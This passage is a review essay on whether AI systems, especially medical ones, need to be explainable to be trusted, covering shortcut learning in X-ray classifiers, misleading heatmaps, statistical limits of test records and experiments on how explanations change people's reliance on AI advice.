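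Ferrario and Loi doubt, on the basis of argument rather than experiments, that explanations of medical AI can meet either condition for the doctor who uses it. An explanation describes how a system works or why it gave a certain output, whereas the doctor's belief concerns how often the system is right, which developers can test directly. It would be a mistake to consider an explainable model that did well on a few cases more reliable than an unexplainable one that did well on many more cases of more kinds. Developers may use explanations to find and fix faults, but it is the improved model's test results that justify trusting it.

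An example illustrates their doubt about monitoring. A dermatologist thinks a skin lesion is harmless, but an AI system classifies it as cancer. The system is more accurate on average than doctors with similar experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. An explanation then shows that the pixels that most influenced the classification were far from the lesion, and the dermatologist decides to ignore the system. The explanation was useful, but the dermatologist used it to monitor the system, which is hardly an example of trusting the system more.

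Explanations could, however, give the *patient* reason to trust the dermatologist and the system as a pair. If explanations help the dermatologist catch some of the system's errors, the pair is more reliable, and the patient has less need of a second opinion. Patients seldom have test results for a particular doctor working with a particular system, so they can treat the availability of explanations as a rough sign of the pair's reliability. Ferrario and Loi accept the odd-sounding consequence that the public can trust AI only if they can trust its users not to trust it completely.

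Monitoring a system now can justify monitoring it less later, which weakens the doubt about monitoring. A dermatologist might study the explanations of the first 200 results, find that the system always concentrated on the lesion, and then stop checking. Ferrario and Loi reply that earlier checks can increase later trust only by leading to a more reliable system, which tests would have to confirm. But the dermatologist can gain better evidence about the system even if the system stays the same. That evidence would still add nothing if, as their other doubt suggests, tests already establish everything a user needs to know about reliability.

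Trust that meets all of Ferrario and Loi's conditions also meets the Simple View's, because a system must be trustworthy for its trustworthiness to cause anyone's belief.

### What a good test score can hide

The best reason to think tests leave something out is that a system can learn a *shortcut*, a feature that happens to go along with the right answer in the available data. Suppose a network learns to detect pneumonia from the X-rays of two hospitals. One treats most of the pneumonia patients, and its scanner leaves a mark in the corner of every image. By looking for the mark, the network can pass tests that use new X-rays from the same hospitals, but the mark won't help at a third hospital. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the people watching it.

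Something similar happened when Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Of the X-rays, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH were labelled as showing pneumonia. The researchers scored the network by the probability that it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two original sources but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. Ranking the original sources' X-rays only by where they came from scored 0.861, because more than nine in ten of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of those without it came from the NIH.

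To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues built training sets of equal size that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source.

| Pneumonia in the training X-rays | Score on new X-rays from the same sources | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The unbalanced training set made the network look much better in tests on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data, and apparently made it worse on X-rays from elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

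The comparison shows that the networks used the source of an image, but not how they recognised it. To find out how, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the source, which it did for over 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heatmaps showed that this network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The heatmaps also showed that covering the token wouldn't solve the problem, since most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source with at least 95% certainty.

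Other writers sometimes oversimplify this case. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) says that the pneumonia network based its predictions on hospital-specific markers, but the heatmaps of the token came from the network that identified hospitals. A blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, provides more direct evidence with heatmaps from a pneumonia network. For one X-ray, the network seems to have responded to how the image was framed. It made the right prediction "even though it missed the actual imaging finding", so a test would count that prediction as a success.

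A reliabilist can reply that the hospital should have sorted the results by source. The network that scored 0.931 overall scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones. Its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its score on either original source, and the overall score had been misleading from the start. This is correct, but one has to know to sort by source, and explanations can reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't yet know which groups to compare.

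Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) describe such a case in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They used an existing medical image model to build a classifier that detects COVID-19 in X-rays from two collections. Its accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over patients with and without the disease. This average hid a difference between the collections. The classifier got every X-ray right in one, but in the other it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who didn't have it. Their explanation method identifies which parts of two images make a model treat them as similar. For pairs of patients with COVID-19, the important parts were pieces of text printed on the X-rays. The researchers could find this out without knowing which collection an image came from.

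Kauffmann and colleagues also used explanation to anticipate a failure. A system that inspected products for manufacturing defects turned out to depend partly on very fine detail in irrelevant parts of the photographs. When they switched to a better resizing method that smoothed out this detail, the share of defects the system missed rose from 4% to 26%.

### When the explanation misleads

Explanations can also suggest shortcuts that don't exist. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one set of training pictures, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In another, half of each did, and in a third, none did. The watermark helped to distinguish cats from dogs only in the first set. Networks trained on that set scored 0.92, but their score fell to 0.79 on pictures in which the watermark was equally common on cats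 and dogs, which shows that they had used it. But five popular heatmap methods highlighted the watermark for all the networks. The presence of a watermark in the picture accounted for more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the heatmaps marked that area, while its role in training accounted for at most 3%. The heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detecting filter.

A doctor who sees a scanner mark highlighted on a heatmap therefore can't conclude that the network used it. Clark and colleagues did not test every method, but two of the five they tested were versions of the technique that Kauffmann and colleagues built on. Kauffmann and colleagues have stronger evidence for their diagnosis than a heatmap alone, because they also changed the images. Explanations suggested that a general-purpose image model was recognising garbage trucks by their logos, and when the researchers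 inserted a logo into every truck picture, the model's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

Researchers can catch some shortcuts without an explanation such as a heatmap. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites one study in which covering the lungs in chest X-rays did not change how well some models detected COVID-19, and another in which a system identified Alzheimer's disease almost perfectly from only the silent parts of recordings.

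But testing at more hospitals may not be enough. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Since doctors everywhere use chest tubes, this network might pass tests at every hospital and then miss the collapse in emergency patients who don't have a tube yet. A test on untreated patients would expose the problem, but someone would have to think of it, and an explanation could give them the idea.

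The shortcut argument gives strong support for using explanations as evidence, especially for developers and auditors who can follow them up with tests, but it doesn't show that every doctor needs an explanation of every reading. A defender of the Simple View can accept the whole argument. A network that relies on a scanner mark isn't trustworthy at detecting pneumonia, because it is disposed to find pneumonia only where the disease happens to coincide with the mark, and the explanation helps people discover this.

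### Better decisions and fewer repeated mistakes

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) asks instead whether people should *use* opaque systems when the stakes are high. Many philosophers think a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation because it will lead to the best outcomes. Buijsman argues that explanation is often necessary even if only outcomes matter, because AI systems rarely make high-stakes decisions alone.

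Suppose a doctor and a scan reader each classify the same 100 spots as harmless or cancerous. Both classify 75 correctly and 5 incorrectly. They disagree on the other 20, where the reader is right on 15 and the doctor on 5. The reader's accuracy is 90%, but the accuracy of the final decisions depends on how the doctor handles the disagreements. The doctor would get 80 right by never deferring to the reader, 90 by always deferring, and 95 by deferring only when the reader is right.

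People often handle such disagreements badly. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, people did no better with an 86% accurate system than without it. Good explanations should help people notice when the system is wrong and when it is worth following, but the evidence on whether current methods do this is mostly discouraging.

Explanations also help people correct mistakes afterwards. Someone refused insurance can point out an error in the data without knowing how the insurer reasoned, but needs to know the reasoning to dispute it. Developers have a similar problem. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, anyone could guess that the moon's colour and shape were the cause. Subtler mistakes are harder to trace, and will probably happen again if nobody can trace them. Over several years, a less accurate system that people can correct might lead to better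 decisions than a more accurate one they can't.

Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system produces better outcomes despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based reason to reject it. People can also use such a system without having to explain it, because they mainly need an explanation of the final *decision*. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system examined each mammogram independently, and women whom either flagged went for further tests. Doctors could then use those tests to explain the diagnosis. A health insurer might let a system approve claims but send the rest to an employee who decides without its help, so that anyone whose claim is rejected can hear the reasons from the person who rejected it.

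None of this conflicts with the Simple View, since Buijsman explicitly makes no claim about what justifies belief. A radiologist might rationally trust an excellent but opaque AI system for reading scans, while the hospital has good reason not to buy it because most of the staff would make worse decisions with it. But the argument is an objection to inferring from the Simple View that explanation matters only for trust.

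### What people affected by a decision are owed

People affected by an AI system's decisions often don't use the system themselves. A mortgage applicant may never see the system that scores the application, and may have no view about whether to trust it. But several philosophers Buijsman discusses think such people are owed an explanation. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need one to stand up for their own interests, both in planning what to do and in challenging unfair decisions. Seth Lazar argues that AI systems give some people power over others, and that this power is legitimate only if those who exercise it can explain how they use it. Both arguments would apply even if explanations didn't improve decisions.

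The problem is also political when governments use these systems, because opaque algorithms, Pamuk argues, make it harder for citizens to scrutinise the state. Publishing technical details, or telling people how they could have obtained a different result, can still leave them dependent on experts and officials. Pamuk therefore recommends explaining, in terms the public can understand, how a whole system distributes benefits and burdens and who is responsible for it.

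Such obligations are separate from a user's trust. A bank employee might rationally trust a credit-scoring system, on overwhelming evidence that it is accurate and fair, while the bank still owes a rejected applicant an explanation. A bank that used a terrible system could meet the same obligation by explaining the bad reasons behind its decision. A defender of the Simple View can therefore accept that people have a right to explanation. Trust and the right to explanation overlap only where explaining is part of the system's job, as Simion and Kelp think it is in credit scoring. A system that scores accurately but can't explain its scores is then untrustworthy at explaining, though it may still be trustworthy at scoring.

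### Reasons why a decision is correct

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that "algorithmic justifiability trumps transparency". A transparent system lets people see how it reached a decision, while a justifiable one gives them reasons why the decision is correct, whether or not the system used those reasons. What motivates a person's action can also differ from what justifies it. In their example, hatred might motivate a terrorist to bomb a synagogue, but it doesn't justify the bombing.

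A scan reader could become more justifiable if a second program wrote an argument for each of its readings. The argument might be that a spot is probably cancer because it has doubled in size since last year and has a ragged edge. The doctor could check both claims on the scans. If they are true and good evidence of cancer, the doctor has a reason to order a biopsy, even if the scan reader reached its answer another way. Doctors already accept reasons like these from colleagues, as when a radiologist points to the plaques on a scan.

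The danger is that the program will write a convincing argument for a wrong reading. When the scan is easy to interpret, it is plausible that such an argument will usually contain a mistake that an expert may notice. This is less reassuring in difficult cases, where the doctor most wants help. In the survey by Wagner and Schlippe, half the physicians trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

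The Simple View can accommodate justifiability, which may reduce the need for trust. A doctor who checks the argument and finds it sound has a reason to act that doesn't depend on whether the reader is trustworthy. In Nguyen's sense, this doctor isn't trusting the reader.

However, justifiability is no substitute for transparency when people are checking whether a network relies on shortcuts. Suppose a network correctly reports pneumonia because it has detected a hospital's metal token in the corner of the X-ray. A second program could still justify the report by accurately pointing out a cloudy patch in the lung. Doctors at that hospital might see a sound argument for every correct reading, but a hospital that doesn't use the token couldn't tell from those arguments that the network might fail there.

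## The case for trust without explanation

A hospital can find out how often a network is right without knowing whether it relies on a metal token. Baron argues that this kind of information can be enough for appropriate trust.

Baron argues against the common idea, taken up by governments, that people need explanations to trust AI. In an interview for *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of the Australian radio programme Philosopher's Zone, he discusses an Australian government policy of September 2024. The policy notes that low public trust in AI slows adoption, and it recommends explainability as a remedy.

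### Which kinds of trust need explanation

Baron distinguishes seven notions of trust and sorts them into moderate and strong ones. The moderate ones include Nguyen's unquestioning attitude and Nickel's notion of trust as giving a system *discretionary authority*, much as someone who grants power of attorney lets a lawyer make certain decisions for them. For Baron, a doctor who trusts an AI that reads scans in this way holds that it ought to work as its makers said it would. If it doesn't, the doctor may have a complaint against the makers, like the buyer of a faulty car, but not against the AI.

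Strong notions of trust involve the motives of the one being trusted. If you trust someone to look after your cat, you may expect them to do it out of goodwill, or because they feel morally obliged. Baron thinks this sort of trust is reasonable only if you understand why the person acts as they do. If we trusted AI in this way, we would need to understand how it makes its decisions. But he thinks we shouldn't trust AI in this way, because current systems have no minds and so no goodwill or moral commitments. On his view, then, explanation is necessary only for kinds of trust that we shouldn't place in AI.

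Baron may concede too much about strong trust. You learn about a cat-sitter's goodwill mostly from what they have done, such as cancelling a weekend away when the cat was ill. This is some evidence of their motives, but it is still a track record, and it is much less than people usually want when they ask for an explanation of an AI system.

For the moderate notions, Baron begins with reliance. Researchers can measure a diagnostic system's accuracy without looking inside it, by comparing its outputs with the diseases patients turn out to have, and they can repeat this for patients in America, Australia and Europe. Baron also argues that nobody needs to be able to explain the system. A critic might object that somebody must, just as a driver who knows nothing about engines depends on people who do. Baron replies with an imaginary case in which you find an alien object in a field, and it turns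 out to suggest recipes that suit your tastes. You use it for a long time and its suggestions are consistently very good. Nobody can explain how it works, even in principle, but it seems fine to rely on it. Knowing that someone could explain it would make relying on it easier, but that doesn't make an explanation necessary.

Baron thinks the same evidence can support an unquestioning attitude. He adds, much as Nguyen does, that people sometimes adopt this attitude for practical reasons. This second point is weaker, because a hurried doctor has practical reasons to stop questioning even a bad scan reader. The justification for trust therefore has to come mostly from the evidence.

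Robertson describes Baron's requirement as "a sound inductive basis", which could mean either a basis that any careful person would accept or one that rests on good tests. The doctor whose trial report came from mixed-up files met the first standard but not the second. Under the first, the doctor could appropriately trust an untrustworthy reader, contrary to the Simple View. Under the second, the doctor's trust was inappropriate, and Baron's requirement is much closer to the Simple View's. Neither standard requires the doctor to have an explanation.

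### How much a clean record shows

Statistics can make the inductive basis more precise. Suppose a system fails at a rate *p*, and we test it on *n* independent cases. The probability that it gets through all of them without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, we set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

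*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which means that if the true rate were any higher, a run this long without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

| Trials without a failure | Approximate upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

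After a month of good dinners, the owner of the alien device can be fairly confident that it fails less than one time in ten, which is reliable enough for dinner. To be similarly confident that a scan reader misses fewer than one large tumour in 1,000, a doctor would need to see it catch 3,000 large tumours without a miss. If it missed one of them, the doctor could only be that confident that it misses fewer than about 1.6 in 1,000.

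The trials also have to be independent. Ten scans each from 300 patients are much weaker evidence than one scan each from 3,000 patients, because a reader that gets one scan of a tumour wrong will probably get other scans of the same tumour wrong.

The most important assumption is that use resembles testing. Suppose the reader had its 3,000 clean trials on a hospital's old scanner, and the hospital then buys a new one that produces a tenth of its scans. If the failure rate is *p* on the old scanner and *r* on the new one, the overall rate is 0.9*p* + 0.1*r*. The trials show that 0.9*p* is probably below 0.09%, but they don't measure *r*. If *r* is 30%, the overall rate could be about 3.1%, or 31 times the bound. Testing another 30,000 scans from the old scanner would not reveal this.

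Choosing test cases at random from the hospital's own patients helps, but small groups remain a problem. If one patient in 100 has an unusual anatomy, a random sample of 3,000 patients will include about 30 of them. Even if the reader makes no mistakes on those 30, the upper bound on the error rate for this group is still 10%.

The alien device avoids most of these difficulties because every dinner tests it under the conditions of use and the owner knows the result within the hour, whereas a doctor may not learn for two years that a "harmless" spot was cancer. But even the device could have a fault that tasting its dinners would never detect. If an ingredient it often uses slowly damages the liver, 1,000 delicious dinners are no evidence against this. An explanation of how the device picks ingredients might reveal the danger, as explanations can reveal shortcuts in a network. A blood test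 could also reveal it, but the owner would have to think of having one.

### Does opacity rule out trust?

Fan holds that opacity disqualifies a system as an object of trust. If so, the owner of the alien device should never trust it, no matter how many good dinners it provides. Robertson replies that Baron's case for trusting unexplainable systems is stronger than Fan thinks.

An explanation might reveal motives, as in the case of the cat-sitter. Baron already accepts that some kinds of trust require such an explanation, but thinks AI has no motives to reveal. Defending Fan's conclusion on this basis would require a kind of trust that an AI system could deserve and that depended on its reasons as well as its results.

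The explanation might instead make up for a weakness in induction. Duede (2022) argues that "brute inductive considerations", such as the past reliability of deep learning, can't ground scientists' reliance on these models. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* calls trust naïve if it rests solely on the principle that future events will be like past ones. These criticisms apply to a doctor who trusts a new AI scan reader because neural networks have generally done well, since the success of a translation system is hardly evidence about tumours. They are less convincing against a hospital that has tested the reader on patients like its own and tests it again whenever the scanner changes. That hospital has specific reasons, unrelated to the network's inner workings, to expect the future to resemble the past.

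Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, point out that people have trusted paracetamol for decades, although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. They attribute this trust largely to clinical trials and the institutions behind them. If the public believed that a drug regulator didn't care about patients' safety, its approval would create little trust. Anyone who thinks opacity rules out trust must either say that trust in paracetamol is inappropriate too or explain why software is different.

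A tablet's chemistry stays the same from year to year, but a company can replace the model inside a scan reader overnight, so an old trial may have tested a different model. This is a good reason to repeat the trial after an update, but an explanation of the old model would also be out of date.

Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding isn't sufficient for trust. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it penalises patients who drive red sports cars. Someone who understood this algorithm would trust it less. The example is convincing, but it also shows that explanations can reveal unfair rules. A patient who couldn't see this rule might have gone on trusting the algorithm, and nobody would think to compare outcomes by the colour of people's cars.

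Explanations don't remove the need for trust either. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), a paper on military systems, argues that explanations won't solve the problem unless people trust both the system and its explanations. A doctor checking whether a heatmap is accurate usually has to depend on tests of the heatmap method. Baron would use the same kind of evidence to assess the scan reader itself.

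### When a system owes an explanation

Simion and Kelp agree with Baron that a system can deserve trust without being explainable, but they think whether it needs to be explainable depends on its function. So in their view, a credit scoring system plausibly has to provide explanations to applicants, while a diagnostic system often doesn't have to provide them to patients.

Their own theory makes this a claim about history. A credit scorer has an etiological function of explaining its scores only if doing so helped to keep credit scorers in use. Applicants' need for explanations doesn't show that it did. Lenders have presumably kept credit scorers mainly because the scorers predict who will repay. If a law required lenders to give reasons, and they stopped using scorers that couldn't supply them, explaining might become part of the function. Designers could also make it part of the design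 function. But in a country without such a law, a scorer whose designers didn't do this might have no function of explaining its scores, even though applicants there need the reasons just as much.

Baron can avoid these questions about unquestioning trust, which requires no theory of obligation. The chatbot that reads chest scans excellently, although its makers never intended it to, isn't trustworthy at reading scans on Simion and Kelp's account, but Baron's account allows a doctor who has seen a good enough trial to appropriately stop questioning it. Giving it discretionary authority is more difficult, because the doctor would have to hold that it ought to read scans well, and its makers have never said that it would. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* similarly emphasises the commitments that practitioners make when they invite doctors to trust an AI system. The obligations these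 commitments create come from what people have said and done, so a doctor can learn about them more easily than about the history of a kind of software.

Baron allows that people may be owed explanations. On Philosopher's Zone, he discusses a person who is told by the Australian welfare agency to repay a large debt. If officials can say only that the AI worked it out, the person can't effectively challenge the decision. Baron also suggests that relying on things we don't understand might get society into trouble in the long run, and that more intelligible systems could be worth some loss of efficiency. He treats this as partly a political question.

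### Questioning a system and trusting it

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2023, argues that using explanations well and trusting a system require incompatible attitudes. An AI system's explanation improves a doctor's decisions only if the doctor critically examines whether it supports the output. But trusting the system means putting questions about its reliability out of mind. A doctor who trusts the system is therefore disposed not to examine its explanations critically.

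Ferrario and Loi ask when explanations lead to trust. The paper builds on their work by asking whether explanations can still serve their purpose once people trust the system. In one example, a clinician named Zoe uses an AI system that helps her prescribe. If Zoe has contributed her expertise to developing the system and thinks it suits her needs, she is less likely to question it, even though she might have been the person best able to spot its mistakes.

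An experiment that Buijsman describes shows how harmful this attitude can be. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was only 75% accurate, and they spent less time and made fewer clicks. The experiment did not test explanations, but it suggests that people who come to depend on a good system may stop looking closely enough to benefit from one.

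Questioning a system conflicts with trusting it when one person tries to do both at once, but the same person can do them at different times. A doctor could study the explanations for 20 scans every Friday and ignore them the rest of the week. *Attitudinal Tensions* also suggests having different people question the system and trust it. A hospital's auditors could examine the explanations while its doctors trust the system, and if something went wrong, investigators could use the explanations to find out why.

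This arrangement fits Baron's view, since the doctors' trust doesn't depend on their having explanations. It also fits the explainability view, which requires only that users *can* get an explanation. But if doctors who trust a system will rarely look at its explanations, it is less clear why merely having them available should make that trust rational.

### Why explanation can fail between ideal parties

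Even a doctor who wants an explanation may not get one in time. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Nghi Truong, Phanish Puranam and Ilia Tsetlin present a model in which explanation can fail even when both parties are rational, honest and motivated, communicate perfectly and share some knowledge.

The model represents what the explainer knows as a network of *N*ᴿ linked concepts, one of which needs explaining. The listener already shares *N*ᴷ of the others. To succeed, the explainer must find a shared concept and connect it to the new one. Suppose an engineer wants to explain a diagnostic system to a doctor. The system combines the votes of many decision trees. Comparing it to getting several second opinions would work well, but the engineer may start with the mathematics and run out of time before thinking of the comparison.

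In the simplest version, every concept is linked to every other, and the explainer tries them one at a time in random order. The expected number of attempts is

*E*(*T*) = *N*ᴿ / (*N*ᴷ + 1).

An explainer with 300 concepts who shares 29 of them with the listener needs 10 attempts on average. With only 2 shared concepts, the average rises to 100. A greater expert who has 3,000 concepts and shares 29 also needs 100 on average, so expertise can make explaining harder.

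Neither party knows how many concepts they share, and each failure makes a large overlap less likely. If every possible overlap was equally likely at first, the chance of success is 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two. Suppose success is worth 10 and an attempt is worthwhile only if its expected benefit is at least 1.5. After five failures, the next attempt has a 1/7 chance of success and an expected benefit of about 1.4, so it is rational to give up. But if the parties share 29 of the explainer's 300 concepts, the first five attempts will all fail about 60% of the time.

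Truong and colleagues consider this a best case, because real concepts have far fewer links, which makes the search harder. But a good teacher doesn't choose concepts at random. An engineer who has explained the system to 50 doctors will start with second opinions and finish the search at once. The model therefore shows only that explanation can fail under otherwise ideal conditions, which doesn't mean it must usually fail.

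The model also doesn't show that trust is rational when explanation fails, since the doctor could reject the output. Truong and colleagues propose that AI systems earn trust through verifiable track records in particular domains, which is close to Baron's inductive basis. They regard trust as an inferior substitute for explanation, because someone who accepts a conclusion on trust can't easily adapt it to new cases or teach it to others. They also warn that language models can produce spurious explanations that seem compelling. In the model, every path to a shared concept is genuine, but in practice a doctor in a hurry may be unable to tell a genuine explanation from one that only sounds familiar.

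### What withholding trust can cost

Refusing to trust an unexplained system does the most harm when the system is much better than the people who would otherwise decide. A recent example is MAI-DxO, which Microsoft presented in October 2026 in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and in a study in *Science*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before diagnosing them. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. Park (2026), in a Korean report for iNews24, says that there were 304 of these cases and that physicians without references were right 22% of the time. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

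If the rates for the hard cases applied to the same 100 patients, the system would correctly diagnose at least 47 patients whom a physician with references would misdiagnose. A physician who ignored the system because it gave no explanation would be taking a serious risk with those patients. Buijsman reports a more general argument from Alex London that where medicine lacks a good understanding of causes, preferring explainable systems to more accurate ones can leave patients undiagnosed or expose them to unnecessary tests. The argument assumes that hospitals must choose between accuracy and explainability. Buijsman notes that studies have found no clear trade-off between the two, so a hospital should first check whether an equally accurate explainable system exists.

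MAI-DxO produces written reasoning by simulating a panel of doctors who propose, debate and check diagnoses. A physician might find the debate helpful, but, like other written reasoning from language models, it may not correctly explain why the system reached its answer. The physician could still follow up a suggested diagnosis with a further test. In that case the system would be useful even to someone who didn't trust it, and withholding trust would mainly mean spending time and money on checking.

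EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. The comparison with generalists working alone may overstate the system's advantage, because specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases, as Park reports from TechCrunch. Journals also publish unusual cases, while many people in a waiting room have something common or nothing seriously wrong. A high score on published cases therefore doesn't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a rare disease.

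Real patients also forget symptoms and misunderstand questions, and their doctors have to decide whether to follow the system. Microsoft has arranged to study the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers could gather evidence safely by recording its diagnoses without showing them to the doctors, then comparing them with what the patients turned out to have. Each patient would then be a test under conditions close to those of actual use, as each dinner is for the owner of the alien device, though some results would take months.

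## Experiments on explanations and users' trust

Developers often add explanations to AI systems in the hope that people will trust the systems more. Researchers can test whether explanations raise trust at all, and whether they raise it only when a system deserves it. The second test is harder and matters more to the question of rational trust.

Suppose a hospital has an excellent scan reader and a poor one, and adds a paragraph of reasons to every reading from both. If the doctors then trust both readers more, the explanations have increased their misplaced trust in the poor reader without helping them tell the two apart. Both readers produce these paragraphs equally well, so the paragraphs are not evidence that a reader is good. Ferrario and Loi therefore count an explanation as fostering trust only if it justifies the user's belief that the system is trustworthy.

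### The correlation between explainability and trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) is a meta-analysis. Atf and Lewis searched three databases for work from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both explainability and trust, and found 1,305 records. They excluded studies that used incorrect statistical methods or didn't report the figures they needed, such as sample sizes and correlations, which left 90 studies.

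Atf and Lewis found a pooled correlation of about 0.2 (0.196 in their table and 0.194 in their text), where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suppose 100 of 200 users get explanations, and all 200 are divided into a more trusting half and a less trusting half. A correlation of 0.2 would put 60 of the users with explanations in the more trusting half, along with 40 of those without. Atf and Lewis sometimes call the relationship moderate, but it is weak by the scale they cite.

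Results also vary widely around this average. Atf and Lewis attribute about 78% of the variation to real differences between studies rather than chance. They estimate the variance of the underlying correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If those correlations follow a bell curve, most lie between roughly 0 and 0.4, so explainability may be almost unrelated to trust in some settings.

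The meta-analysis has other limits. A correlation doesn't show that explanations caused the trust. Atf and Lewis count 60 studies that measured trust with surveys and questionnaires and 30 that used methods such as interviews and observation. They say they excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, but they don't explain how they got correlations from those 30. Most importantly, the pooled figure doesn't separate trust in good systems from trust in bad ones, so it isn't evidence for or against the Simple View. The result should still disappoint developers who expect explanations to win users over.

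Explanations may help clinicians more. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found 33 assessments of whether explanations affected clinicians' trust or confidence. Trust rose in 24 of them, seven had mixed results, one found no significant effect, and one found that trust fell because the explanations marked the wrong places on the image. The review also reports that diagnosis improved in 23 of the 34 studies that measured decisions. But at least one of those improvements, from 82.5% to 88.5% in a study of neurosurgical diagnosis, came from AI assistance that included explanations, so the effect of the explanations can't be separated from the effect of the AI's answers.

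Questionnaires are also a poor guide to what people do with bad advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 fictional cases each. Every case came with a recommendation, and 11 of the recommendations were wrong. The participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it before learning whether it was correct. On a seven-point scale, they trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. The study didn't compare recommendations with and without explanations, but it gives a reason to doubt conclusions about explanations that rest only on what users say about their trust.

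### Following right and wrong advice

Researchers can avoid this problem by recording how often people follow advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among the most experienced. Explanations would be valuable if they prevented some of these mistakes.

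To find out whether they do, researchers need to look at correct and incorrect advice separately. Suppose a user chooses between two answers with the help of an AI system that is right with probability *p*. Let *a* be the rate at which the user follows correct advice, and *b* the rate at which the user follows incorrect advice. The user gets the answer right by following correct advice or rejecting incorrect advice, so the user's accuracy is

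*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

If an explanation makes the user more agreeable and raises both *a* and *b* by the same amount *d*, accuracy changes by

*pd* − (1 − *p*)*d* = (2*p* − 1)*d*.

An explanation that makes people follow a system's advice more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, will raise their accuracy whenever the system is right more than half the time. If the system is right 75% of the time, following its advice 10 percentage points more often will raise their accuracy by 5 points. They will seem to have benefited from understanding the system, although they are no better at spotting its mistakes. With a system that is right 40% of the time, the same explanation would lower their accuracy by 2 points.

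In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured how often people followed correct and incorrect AI advice. They showed 16 used-car listings to each of 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience with used cars. Participants decided whether each asking price was reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them also saw a written explanation of the advice. Those with explanations got about 3 percentage points more decisions right. They followed correct advice more often, but also followed incorrect advice slightly more often, and the researchers could not detect a difference between the two effects.

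The same experiment tested another way of revealing how the system worked. GPT-5.1 had assessed each price from the photographs alone, from the technical details alone, and from both together, and some participants saw all three assessments. Seeing them made participants more likely to accept the overall advice when the two separate assessments agreed, but had no effect on their decisions when the two disagreed. Agreement was not a good reason to trust the advice more, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate assessments agreed.

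*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with factual questions. In the study, 308 Americans each answered eight hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from a fictional language model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

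| Experiment and what the researchers added | Followed correct advice | Followed incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| Car prices: explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
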